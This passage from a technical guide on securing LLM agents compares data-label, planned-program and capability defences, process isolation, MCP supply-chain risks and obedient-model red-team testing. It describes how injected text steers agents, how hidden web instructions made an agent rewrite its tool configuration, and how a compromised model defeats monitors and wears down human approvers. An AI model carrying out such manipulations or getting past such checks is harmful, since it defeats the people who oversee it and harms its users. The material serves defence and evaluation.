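When the planning model needs to know something about hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. Software forces the answer into that form, and the answer's label records both its form and its source. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a refund but refuse free text from the same source. A policy for email can require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, but allow untrusted text in the body.

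A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which limits how much an attacker can convey through it. But 54 such answers can convey any 16-digit card number, so the designer should also limit how many answers a task can use. Even one false answer can cost a seller money, because a customer who lies about a kettle arriving broken may need only a single "yes" to get a refund.

FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Some injections succeeded with the policy checks off, so hiding values isn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

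At least one mainstream product now includes this design. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, though its documentation still describes FIDES as experimental. Adoption is far from widespread. The frameworks in Mellafe Zuvic's June audit didn't authorise individual calls by default, so they weren't enforcing labels by default either.

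### CaMeL: a program with a source for every value

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's answer to the flaw in the two-model pattern, fixes more of the agent's behaviour in advance. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads untrusted text. For the kettle, the program might look like this, where ask_reader calls the quarantined model:

```
ticket = read_ticket()
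item = ask_reader("Which item is broken?", ticket, options=[item_1, item_2])
refund_item(item, reason="broken")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. It records that the item came from the ticket, and the shop's policy can allow this because both options are Ana's own purchases. If the program also took a bank account from the ticket, the interpreter would record that too, and the policy could block payments to it. In the Bob example, a policy can allow the email if the address is already on a trusted list and otherwise require the user's approval.

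As in plan-then-execute, the shop couldn't use Ana's ticket as the request, so its developers would have to write the program or the request themselves.

The design also improves privacy because the provider of the planning model sees only the request. A company could use a powerful cloud model to plan and a small local model to read private data. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries about approval fatigue.

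Aljumaily and colleagues cite 2025 figures in which agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, which suggested that its protection reduced task completion only slightly. Later tests were less favourable. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but kept only 31.0% of useful work. It completed nothing for three agents that handled GitHub, daily-life and shopping tasks, because its planner couldn't lay out the whole data flow in advance. Li and colleagues measured 43.1%, also well below the 77% from 2025. Both teams were promoting rival defences, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL, but they tested it on models or tasks that its developers hadn't chosen.

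CaMeL is also hard to adapt to new tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of a second benchmark because a generic adapter would have had to replace its interpreter and purpose-written policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applied CaMeL's idea to groups of agents but ran it without security policies, partly because the results would have depended on which policies the researchers chose. A team that adopts CaMeL should therefore expect to spend much of its effort on the policies.

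### What a compiler can rule out

CaMeL checks data while the program runs. Checking the program beforehand would be safer, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make this difficult. For example, a variable can change type during a run.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes its code in Scala 3. A program can reach a file, a website or a mailbox only through a capability, a value that grants access to it. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use, so the compiler can reject a program before it runs if it uses access it shouldn't have.

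Private data arrives in a sealed wrapper called Classified. The agent's code can apply a function to the contents, but only if the function's list of capabilities is empty. Suppose order contains Ben's order:

```
order.map(o => o.price * 2)          // accepted: it only calculates
order.map(o => sendEmail(ana, o))    // rejected: it uses the mailbox
```

The result of the accepted line stays in the wrapper. The compiler also rejects code that tries to keep a capability after its permitted use has ended, or that uses language features that could hide a capability from the check. The compiler doesn't check whether a file is in the permitted folder, so TACIT does that at run time. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends the type system so that a rule can exclude a whole kind of capability without naming each one.

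If the agent prints private data, its model receives only asterisks while the user sees the real contents. The agent can also send the data to a separate trusted model for a summary, which comes back in the wrapper. This design works when the user is an employee who is allowed to read the data. On a shop's support desk, the user is a customer, so the same feature could show one customer another customer's address. The shop would need wrappers that record whose data they contain and a display that checks who is looking.

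Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 120 task-injection combinations and 11 openly malicious requests. Neither model leaked a secret with the wrapper. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked in 11, eight of them in response to the malicious requests.

They also ran AgentDojo and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures. The percentages show harmless tasks completed.

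| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high with CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini-high with TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable, which overstates TACIT's performance on the workspace and Slack tasks with o4-mini-high. CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks with one model and 74.3% with another, so how much such a design reduces task completion can depend heavily on the model that writes the program.

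Having to write Scala didn't seem to be the main obstacle to using TACIT. On a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a coding benchmark, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. Scala's capability checking is still experimental, and the shop would have to trust the compiler, TACIT's library and the software that runs the code.

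### What counts as a leak

A useful agent has to reveal some data, so a proof of security needs a definition that separates proper disclosure from leaks. One strict definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. Noninterference would rule out a calendar assistant that shares the user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Let *L* be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending text and watching what the agent does. The real agent is relatively secure if

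*L*(real agent) ⊆ *L*(reference agent),

where both agents start with the same memory and trusted inputs. If an injection makes the calendar assistant reveal when the user is free, it passes, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing. If the injection also makes it reveal a password reset code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

Dongol's main result concerns a "fence", which withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The fence has to come before the agent first reads untrusted text, because an injected call could otherwise run before the tools are withdrawn. If the monitor never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages.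 The fence would be too strict for the refund agent, which has to read the ticket before it can issue a refund.

Dongol also analysed small model agents with other defences.

| Defence | Secure when | Leaks when |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of one email | the plan sends its email before reading untrusted text | an injected email uses up the limit first |
| Approval of a tool | no secure case given | an injected email goes out between the approval and the planned email |
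| Approval of an exact call | the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages | the attacker can also time them |
| List of permitted web addresses | the injected text asks for one fixed address | the secret decides whether the agent requests a permitted or a forbidden address, and the attacker sees whether the request went out |
| Two models without labels | no secure case given | the quarantined model copies private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
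| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | the monitor refuses every email with private data, even an honest reply | the attacker can see refused requests, or the plan's next step depends on the quarantined model's answer |
| Spotlighting | the model respects the markers around untrusted text | the model ignores them |

Proof-checking software verified all these results, so the main doubt is whether the models resemble real agents. The definition also misses some leaks. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether one guess at a secret is correct. An attacker who picks the right guess can then distinguish any two secrets, so the definition still counts an injection that reveals the whole secret as secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out.

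CaMeL's developers argued from its design that it is secure, but they didn't prove it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports finding holes in CaMeL's defences and offers a formally verified interpreter, though it tests its own agent only on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Weaknesses that remain

An email to Ana that contains only her own data can still be false. Hostile text can make the model promise her $900, and labels don't prevent this because they record where data came from, not whether it is true. The one AgentDojo attack that succeeded against TACIT was similar. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another one. The shop can reduce the risk by using fixed wording for any sentence about money and taking the amount from its records.

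Labels can also get lost. Odersky and colleagues criticise designs like CaMeL because a value loses its labels once it enters a model's context as ordinary text. The runtime can label the whole context, as FIDES does, but then one untrusted sentence restricts everything that follows. If the agent saves a summary of Ana's ticket in her customer record without a label, another program may later treat it as the shop's own note. The runtime should therefore save the label with the summary and treat any unlabelled data as untrusted.

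An agent can leak private data through its actions without sending the data itself. In one of Dongol's examples, a plan sends either 1 or 0 depending on an answer about private notes. Neither number is secret, so the labels allow both, but the attacker learns something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol hasn't analysed it yet. The time an agent takes can also reveal information, and neither FIDES nor TACIT covers this. Costa and colleagues accept leaks through the choice of calls, because preventing them would mean that once an agent had read anything private, it could make almost no calls that outsiders can see.

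An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance because the next step depends on what it reads. For example, the calls needed for "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" depend on the list, whereas "Summarise my last three emails and send them to me" needs the same calls whatever the emails contain. A plan can include branches for different cases, so that untrusted data can determine which branch runs but can't add a new one. But the number of cases grows quickly. For agents that operate a computer's screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans contained an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. Each extra branch also gives an attacker another way to steer the agent within its plan.

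## Isolating tool code and its dependencies

Refund limits, data labels and fixed plans restrict what the model can make the runtime do, but they don't restrict the code inside a tool. Suppose get_delivery_status uses an open-source HTTP library to contact the courier, and an attacker publishes a malicious release of that library. The model proposes a delivery check, the runtime rightly allows it, and the tool runs the attacker's code.

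If the tool runs inside the runtime's process, the shop's runtime is compromised too. The code can use the payment key directly, bypassing ScopeGate or any similar check. It can also alter the check, because a Python module can replace another module's functions while the program is running. The hostile library could replace the function that checks refunds with one that approves everything, and the log would then show those refunds as properly approved.

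### One process or several

The shop can divide the agent so that a bad library can reach much less. The runtime talks to the model and holds no payment or courier keys. Each tool that contacts an outside service runs in its own process. A credential broker, a small separate program, keeps the long-lived keys and issues temporary ones. A network proxy lets each process connect only to the addresses on its own list.

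| Attacker's goal, using the HTTP library | Everything in one process | Divided layout |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payment key | succeeds | fails, because only the broker has it |
| Copy customers' orders | succeeds, with the runtime's database login | fails, because the courier process has no database login |
| Switch off the refund check | succeeds | fails, because the check runs in another process |
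| Send data to the attacker's server | succeeds | fails, because the proxy connects this process only to the courier |
| Steal the courier credential | gets the shop's permanent key | gets a token for one parcel that expires in minutes |
| Report a false delivery status | succeeds | succeeds |

The attacker gets a new token with every delivery check, so over a busy day the tokens would cover every parcel customers ask about. That is still far less access than the attacker would have with all of the shop's keys.

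As with LiteLLM's start-up file, separate processes help only if the payment process doesn't load the hostile code too. Payments also travel over HTTP, so a developer could easily install the same HTTP library for every process. The payment process can avoid this by using Python's built-in HTTP client.

The broker also needs a rule about which process may receive each credential. If it gives a refund token to any process that requests one, the hostile courier process can get one too. The module that decides on refunds is therefore safest inside the broker. The runtime sends the broker a proposed refund, with proof from the login system of which customer opened the ticket. The broker checks the shop's records and makes the payment itself. Even hostile code in the runtime could then obtain only refunds that the records support, for customers with open tickets.

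### Measures from installation to execution

The divided layout limits the damage hostile code can do once it gets in, and other measures reduce the chance of that happening. The table lists them all in the order they take effect.

| Measure | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked versions with hashes | a new or altered package arriving unnoticed | a version that was already hostile when the shop locked it |
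| A delay before new releases | malware that somebody finds during the delay | malware that stays hidden for longer |
| Publisher attestations | a release that didn't come from the publisher's usual pipeline | a hostile release that did |
| A hash of each tool's description and schema | a silent change to either | a change to the code behind them |
| Process or virtual-machine isolation | access to other processes' memory, files and keys | misuse of whatever the process has; flaws in the isolation |
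| Limited network access | contact with the attacker's own server | leaks through a permitted address |
| Credentials issued per call | use of a stolen credential later or for another job | misuse while the credential is valid |

### Controlling which packages arrive

PyPI advises application developers to use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a hash of its file. The installer then refuses a file whose hash doesn't match. Developers often use `pip freeze` for this purpose, but it records only names and versions, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lock.

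A lock also preserves a bad version if a developer updates the lock while that version is available. PyPI's three-day delay, or "cooldown", reduces this risk, and developers can set it once in the installer. It would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases and the telnyx one, which was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. But a delay helps only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. If everyone waited three days, researchers who scan new uploads would still find some malware, but accidental discoveries, like the crash that exposed the March LiteLLM malware, would come later.

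The cooldown also delays fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose package updates, skip it by default for security fixes. The shop can do the same, provided someone confirms that the release fixes a published flaw.

An attestation is a signed record of how a release was published. PyPI offers attestations through its Trusted Publishers system, and customers can check them to spot a release that bypassed the project's normal process. Attestations could have exposed LiteLLM's March releases if the project had already been using Trusted Publishers, but not the October release, which came from LiteLLM's own pipeline.

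### Renewed approval when a tool changes

A tool server can change its tool descriptions without any installation, so a lock file, which covers packages, won't catch the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool's definition still matches the approved one, and that current clients don't alert users to changes. The runtime therefore has to compare the current definition with the approved one.

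Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server sends notices of changes to its tool list only to clients that have opted in. A hostile server may send none, so the runtime should compare hashes whenever it fetches the list. According to the protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, the list can also vary with the caller's credentials, so a reviewer who logs in with a personal account may see different tools from the ones the agent gets. Server names aren't guaranteed to be unique either, so the shop should choose its own prefixes to distinguish two tools called get_order.

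*SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what deployed software does when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. None of the six products whose behaviour it could determine asked for approval again. One of them, the security scanner mcp-scan, hashed only the tool's description and gave no warning when the schema alone changed. If the supplier of track_parcel added an optional argument for the customer's email address, such a scanner would not detect the change, and the model might supply the address.

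Asking every time has a cost. Across the updates to existing tools in the study, a hash of the whole definition would have required 2,004 new approvals, and 807 of them (40%) concerned only a description or title. A hash of the input schema alone would have required 1,197. A more selective rule compares the inputs that the old schema *S* and the new schema *S*′ accept. If *I*(*S*) is the set of inputs that *S* accepts, the rule skips approval when

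*I*(*S*′) ⊆ *I*(*S*).

This reduced the number to 693, but the rule silently accepted 22 changes that the SchemaCaps system would have referred to a person. SchemaCaps classified seven of these as giving the tool more authority and could not determine whether the other 15 did.

SchemaCaps ignores tool descriptions, which saves approvals but isn't safe enough for a designer who expects hostile text. A hostile supplier would put instructions for the model in the description, so checking it is worth the 807 extra approvals. A company with one outside tool would see very few of them, but one with hundreds might do better to remove some tools than to ask its staff to approve so many changes.

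Approvals also need periodic rechecking. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in a public registry of MCP servers for 89 days. It recommends tying approval to the exact text and regularly rechecking every server, because a team that rechecks mainly the servers with a history of changes will miss changes to others. The study didn't observe live tools, so its results don't show how often a team should check those.

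### Processes, networks and credentials

Two processes that run under the same system account can usually read the same files, including files that hold keys, so each tool needs its own account or container. Containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder but uses more memory. The shop could reasonably run its own short tools in containers and use a virtual machine for code from strangers.

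The protocol's own security guidance leaves most of this to developers. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* document says that clients SHOULD run local servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network. A client that gives every server the user's full rights can still conform. The same document recommends that operators consider an outbound proxy, and it describes several ways around a simple address check:

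- An approved page can redirect the program to an internal address.
- DNS rebinding can switch an approved domain name to an internal address after the check.
- An attacker can write an internal address in an unusual encoding that the check doesn't recognise.

The guidance covers the web addresses that clients open while logging in to a server, but fetch_url has the same weaknesses. One internal address deserves particular attention because it gives cloud credentials to programs on the machine. The guidance advises against writing address checks by hand and names Stripe's Smokescreen proxy as one alternative.

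A strict list of permitted servers works best when it is very short. A tool server that needs one remote server should be able to contact only that one, Bustan of OX Security, the company behind the April 2026 warning about MCP, told bdtechtalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Even then, hostile code could leak data through the permitted service if the attacker has an account there.

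MCP forbids servers to accept a token that wasn't issued for them. This stops an honest server from treating another service's token as valid, but a hostile server can ignore the rule and keep any token it receives, so the shop has to avoid sending it another service's token. The July 2026 revision helps by requiring clients to record which authorisation server issued each credential and never use that credential with any other authorisation server.

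### IsolateGPT

Dividing an agent this way takes time and computing power. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) measured this overhead in *IsolateGPT* for an assistant that runs apps from different developers. They wanted to stop one app from interfering with another. For example, text from a ride-booking app could make the model overstate a competitor's fare.

IsolateGPT puts each app in a separate process called a spoke, with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A central hub connects them. If a user asks it to email a file from a cloud drive, the steps are as follows:

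1. The hub's planning model identifies the email app as the main one and the cloud drive as a helper.
2. The hub's operator, which is ordinary code, starts the email spoke and passes it the request and the data it needs, with the user's permission.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for help with a file. The hub returns the format that requests and replies must follow.
4. The hub passes the request to the cloud-drive spoke and returns the answer. It drops malformed messages, and the user has to approve the exchange at three points unless a saved permission covers it.

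A hostile email could still take over the email app's model, but that model can reach the cloud drive only through the hub. The approval screen also shows whether the request matches the plan the hub made before the email app ran.

IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than a version without isolation on 75.73% of the test queries. That delay would hardly matter for a support desk that answers tickets within minutes. The approvals are a bigger problem because nobody watches the refund agent, so the shop would have to replace the user's decision with fixed rules.

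Wu and colleagues assume that the model and its host are trustworthy, though vulnerable to injection, and they exclude attacks that stay within one app. Their design would therefore not protect against a hostile ticket that leads the model to misuse the refund tool. They released their code and worked with LlamaIndex to offer the design as an optional package. Sandboxing is also optional for developers under MCP's 2026 guidance.

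### The dispute over local MCP servers

Isolation is especially important when an agent's host starts a tool server on its own machine by running a command from its configuration. The host and server then exchange text through the server's standard input and output, which MCP calls a stdio connection.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that this design lets anyone who controls the configuration run any program. The host runs the configured command even if it doesn't start an MCP server, and reports an error only afterwards. OX called the flaw systemic because other products inherit it from MCP's software kits, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

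Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic told OX an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes another reply in which Anthropic called the design "a secure default". The protocol now belongs to a Linux Foundation body, according to Tom's Hardware, but its maintainers take a similar view. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can already run code because somebody started it, and that the connection "is not a sandbox".

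Anthropic's argument is sound for a developer who installs a server on a personal laptop. The developer asked to start a program, and every package installer involves the same risk. The argument is weaker for a website that lets visitors configure servers. OX found that LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, let visitors enter such a command without logging in, so an attacker could approve their own change. LangFlow's developers could have prevented this, but OX replied to Anthropic that "developers are not security engineers" and that the kit should protect them.

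The argument fails if the agent can edit the configuration and no one reviews the edit. OX reports that hidden instructions on a website made the agent in Windsurf, an AI code editor, change its MCP configuration without showing the user what would change, and the new command ran immediately. OX describes the attack as needing no user interaction, although the victim first had to visit the website and copy a prompt from it. If the model is compromised, write access to the configuration file is equivalent to a shell tool. An approval screen helps only if software outside the model displays it and shows the whole command, and even then many users will click "accept".

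OX's proposed changes to the kit don't fully solve this either. One was a flag that developers must set before the kit runs arbitrary commands. A code editor that lets users add their own servers would probably set the flag, and the agent's edit would then work as before. The other, a fixed list of permitted commands, is stronger, but the list must also fix the commands' arguments. Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, and OX got past the restriction by using an option that one of them accepts. The agent must also be unable to edit the list.

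MCP's guidance now requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full, exact command and get explicit approval. An agent that can write to the configuration file could bypass that step. The designer can prevent this by storing the file where the agent's process can't write and allowing changes only through a deployment by staff. Anthropic's assumption about user permission then holds regardless of what the kit does.

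### The gateway as a target

A company with many agents may put a gateway between them and their tools. The gateway holds the keys and checks and logs each call, so developers don't have to repeat this work for every agent. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July 2026 revision of MCP moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, so more companies may now want a gateway.

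But the gateway is itself a program with dependencies, and it holds every key. LiteLLM, the package that attackers poisoned twice in 2026, includes a proxy that acts as this kind of gateway for model providers' keys. LiteLLM also had a version of the local-command flaw, which it has since patched. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the flaw let a logged-in user run commands on the server, which on a gateway is where the keys are.

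Large gateways are hard to review because they translate between the formats of many suppliers, display usage charts and accept settings from administrators. A company can keep those features in one program and move the keys and the final decision into a separate broker with almost no dependencies. If an attacker takes over the larger program, the broker still refuses a $900 refund on a $39 kettle. The company should also build the broker in separate stages, so that tests and code scans can't read the publishing keys. Dholakia and Jaff planned this separation for LiteLLM after the March attack.

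The network has to block tool processes from reaching the payment provider except through the gateway. Otherwise, hostile code that obtains a usable credential can bypass the gateway. If the gateway stops working, calls should fail, because letting them through during an outage gives attackers a reason to cause one.

### What a reviewer can and cannot check

The refund agent's broker only needs to look up a customer's order, calculate what the shop still owes, send one kind of payment request and write a log entry. A developer could write this in a few hundred lines, and a colleague could read all of it in an afternoon. Anyone who wants to add a feature to the broker should have to explain why it can't go elsewhere.

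The layers below it, including the operating system, Python, the encryption library and the database, are too large for the shop to review. The shop has to rely on their developers and install security fixes promptly. Isolation also depends on these layers, so it reduces the amount of code that can steal the payment key but can't reduce it to zero.

When a tool runs on its publisher's servers, the shop can't even review the tool. It can't confirm which version is running, what the server stores or who else receives the data. If the publisher shares its source code, an attestation can show where a released package came from, but it doesn't prove that the server runs that package. An outside audit describes the server only at the time of the audit.

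The shop could ask the supplier of track_parcel for a copy to run itself. It could then lock the version and restrict its network access, but a mistake in the isolation could expose the shop's keys to the supplier's code. Using the remote version keeps the code off the shop's machines and away from those keys, but the supplier can do anything with what the agent sends. The remote version may be safer for a tool that needs only a parcel number. If a tool has to read whole customer records, the shop would do better to run the code itself, in a process with no internet access.

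## Testing the design with a model that obeys the attacker

A colleague who reviews the refund agent's broker may miss a mistake, such as a comparison that lets NaN through. The shop can look for such mistakes by running the whole system with a short hostile script in place of the model. The runtime receives only text from the model, so a script can send it the same kind of text, and the script will never refuse an attacker's request.

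### Running the test

The shop first builds a copy of its system with invented customers, a fake payment provider that records every payment, and a mailbox that keeps every message. The copy uses the same runtime, broker and rules that the live system will use.

1. The tester opens an ordinary ticket from an invented customer, Ana, so that the runtime sets up her permissions in the usual way.
2. A script takes the model's place. It makes a normal call or two and then proposes one that an attacker would want, such as a refund on Ben's order.
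3. The script tries variants of that call. It can write a number as text, supply a list in place of a single value, change the capital letters in an argument's name, add an argument that the schema doesn't mention, or send the same refund twice at once.
4. The tester records every proposed call, every decision and everything the runtime carries out.
5. A separate program reads the fake provider's payments, the mailbox, the database and the text that the runtime returned to the script. It compares them with a list of what Ana's ticket permits, and never consults the broker.
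6. The tester resets the copy and repeats the attacks with the checks switched off.

The last step is to find attacks that could never have worked. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) inserted attack calls after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 combinations of user task and attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks that tried to remove a user from Slack failed every time even without a defence, so their 0% success rate with it is not evidence that the defence works.

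Muruaga's authorisation system blocked every attempt at data theft, but 18 of the 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event, and the system doesn't check individual argument values. Muruaga warns that inserting one call is not always the worst case, because a real attacker could spread calls over many turns or react to refusals. A script that keeps trying variants after a refusal comes closer to the worst case.

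### Judging the effects separately

The program in step 5 can be wrong too. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined the code of an injection benchmark and found errors that had produced believable but false results. The code never delivered 39 of its 43 hostile texts to the agent, but counted all 43 as attack trials. It also recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. A program with this flaw would count Ana's proper $39 refund as a successful attack. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by the arguments of their tool calls, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

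The judge can also count attacks that the runtime stopped as successes. For some attacks, the grader in *MetaPI* (2026) checks whether the agent requested the attacker's call. This is a reasonable way to measure the model, but in the shop's test it would count a refund that the broker had refused. Relying on the broker's log could instead miss a successful attack, because a faulty dispatcher might run a call after the broker has refused it. Checking the fake provider's payments avoids both errors.

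Shaw's test software will not start if there is nowhere to insert a hostile text or if the attacker's goal could never register as achieved. It saves every call with its arguments and result, so others can rescore the runs later. The tester can also check the records by replaying the calls. In *CT0* (2026), replaying all of them in fresh environments reproduced every outcome.

### Why injection benchmarks answer a different question

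In an ordinary injection test, an attack succeeds only if the model proposes a harmful call and the checks miss it. Suppose one agent has no checks, and its model follows 2% of injections. A second agent's model follows 60%, but its checks miss only one harmful call in 30. Attacks would succeed 2% of the time against both, although an attacker who got full control of the first model could do anything its tools allow. If the test replaces the model with a script that always obeys the attacker, the success rate depends only on the interface.

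In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) tested a checker for tool calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack with or without it, so the results couldn't show whether it worked. He then sent 280 attack calls directly to the checker, which blocked 277. He had already fixed gaps in its rules that earlier testing exposed, so it might block a smaller share of new attacks.

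AgentDojo is the standard benchmark of the ordinary kind. *AgentDojo* (2024) lists 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and describes its own attacks as relatively simple. Each case hides an attacker's instruction in something a tool returns. The agent's calls change a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and the benchmark evaluates the result. It reports how many harmless tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attack achieves its goal. AgentDojo therefore measures the effects of the agent's calls, as the shop's test does, but an attack reaches the checks only if the model cooperates.

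Many newer models resist the standard attacks. In *Kairos* (2026), the older GPT-4.1 let through an average of 47.0% of attacks with no defence. In *GRAD* (2026), DeepSeek Flash let through one of 70. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models let through none in 20 banking cases each, although they proposed seven calls that the attacker wanted.

These low scores depend on the attack. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), attacks on the agent's planning stage succeeded 47.3% of the time on AgentDojo tasks against undefended GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections, telling it only which ones had worked. The filter PIGuard had blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Of five defences that had worked well against the fixed attacks, only Progent also worked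 well against the rewritten ones.

Adaptive tests of external checks are rare. *guardscope* (2026) reports only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. That test also failed to break Progent, but it used a single attack template. The test by Ma and colleagues brings the total to at least two. Both tests involved searching for text that would persuade the model, so neither shows what Progent would do with a model that already obeys the attacker.

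AgentSecBench, from Alpay and Alpay, tests whether hostile text can make a model print a specified phrase, reveal another customer's secret or name a forbidden tool. It looks for an exact marker in the model's output, so an output that paraphrased the secret would count as safe. It runs no tools, so it measures only what the model proposes.

The published scores come from 576 runs of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. With no defence, the models named the forbidden tool in 15 of 16 attacks. Markers around the untrusted text reduced this to 11. The models never named the tool when software removed its name from the text first. On the test with a secret, markers increased leaks from three of 16 attacks with no defence to nine. Removing the name wouldn't stop a fully compromised model, which could still propose the tool.

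### Four monitors and the same attacker

Aljumaily and colleagues give the most useful published example of an obedient-model test, because they compare several interfaces using the same judge. Their agent has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools for sending email, running shell commands and changing the settings of industrial equipment. The weakest of their five attackers sends plain injections. Others claim authority, disguise the text, or adapt over up to 25 attempts. The strongest has a fully compromised model, which always obeys and tries every variant of every attack.

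The experiment compared four monitors outside the model. The allow-list checks only the tool's name. Simple argument checks also look at the argument values, and hardened checks resist tricks such as a lookalike domain or a second recipient. Task-bound permissions allow only what the current task needs and also restrict where confidential data may go. The table shows how many of 33 effective attack variants each monitor would admit, and how often attacks succeeded in the simulation.

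| Defence | Variants admitted, of 33 | Success of one disguised injection | Success of the compromised model | Severe harm from the compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings, with or without spotlighting and a detector | does not apply | 7–29% | 100% | 100% |
| Allow-list | 27 | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 15% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 15% | 62% | 8% |
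| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 4% | 23% | 0% |

Simple and hardened checks look equally good against one disguised injection, because that attacker doesn't vary the arguments. Against the compromised model, simple checks do no better than the allow-list, even though they admit nine fewer variants, because an attacker who tries everything needs only one gap per task. A team that tested only with fixed injections could therefore choose the simple checks without noticing this weakness.

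The 23% of attacks that got past task-bound permissions correspond to three of the 13 tasks. Stricter argument checks wouldn't stop these attacks, because the agent did something it was allowed to do but with false or harmful content, such as writing an untrue report or putting a phishing link in a permitted email.

"None severe" also depends on how Aljumaily and colleagues rated harm. They scored each tool from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 8 or higher as severe. Writing a file always scores 3, even if the file is a report that falsely gives a plant's pressure as normal. An operator who relies on that report might well call the result severe.

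The judge in this study didn't use the monitors' decisions, but it wasn't fully independent because it used the same set of authorised actions as the task-bound permissions. This overlap partly explains the low figures in that row. If the set had wrongly included an action, both the monitor and the judge would have accepted it. The shop can reduce this risk by having someone who didn't write the broker's rules work out the permitted results from the refund terms.

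When each of the task-bound monitor's rules had only an 80% chance of being present, the average harm from the compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10.

### Human approval in the simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a person who reviews risky calls. The reviewer caught 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as the workload and the number of repeated requests grew. Without a monitor to back up the reviewer, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. When the reviewer never got worse, the model still succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because it could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

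A cap on approval requests helped, but only a very low one made much difference.

| Requests allowed per episode, with no monitor | Episodes with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| no cap | 100% | 99.5% |

These results are probably optimistic, because Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The refund agent's cap of three requests per ticket would fall between the second and third rows, so the design has to rely mainly on the limits on what staff can approve.

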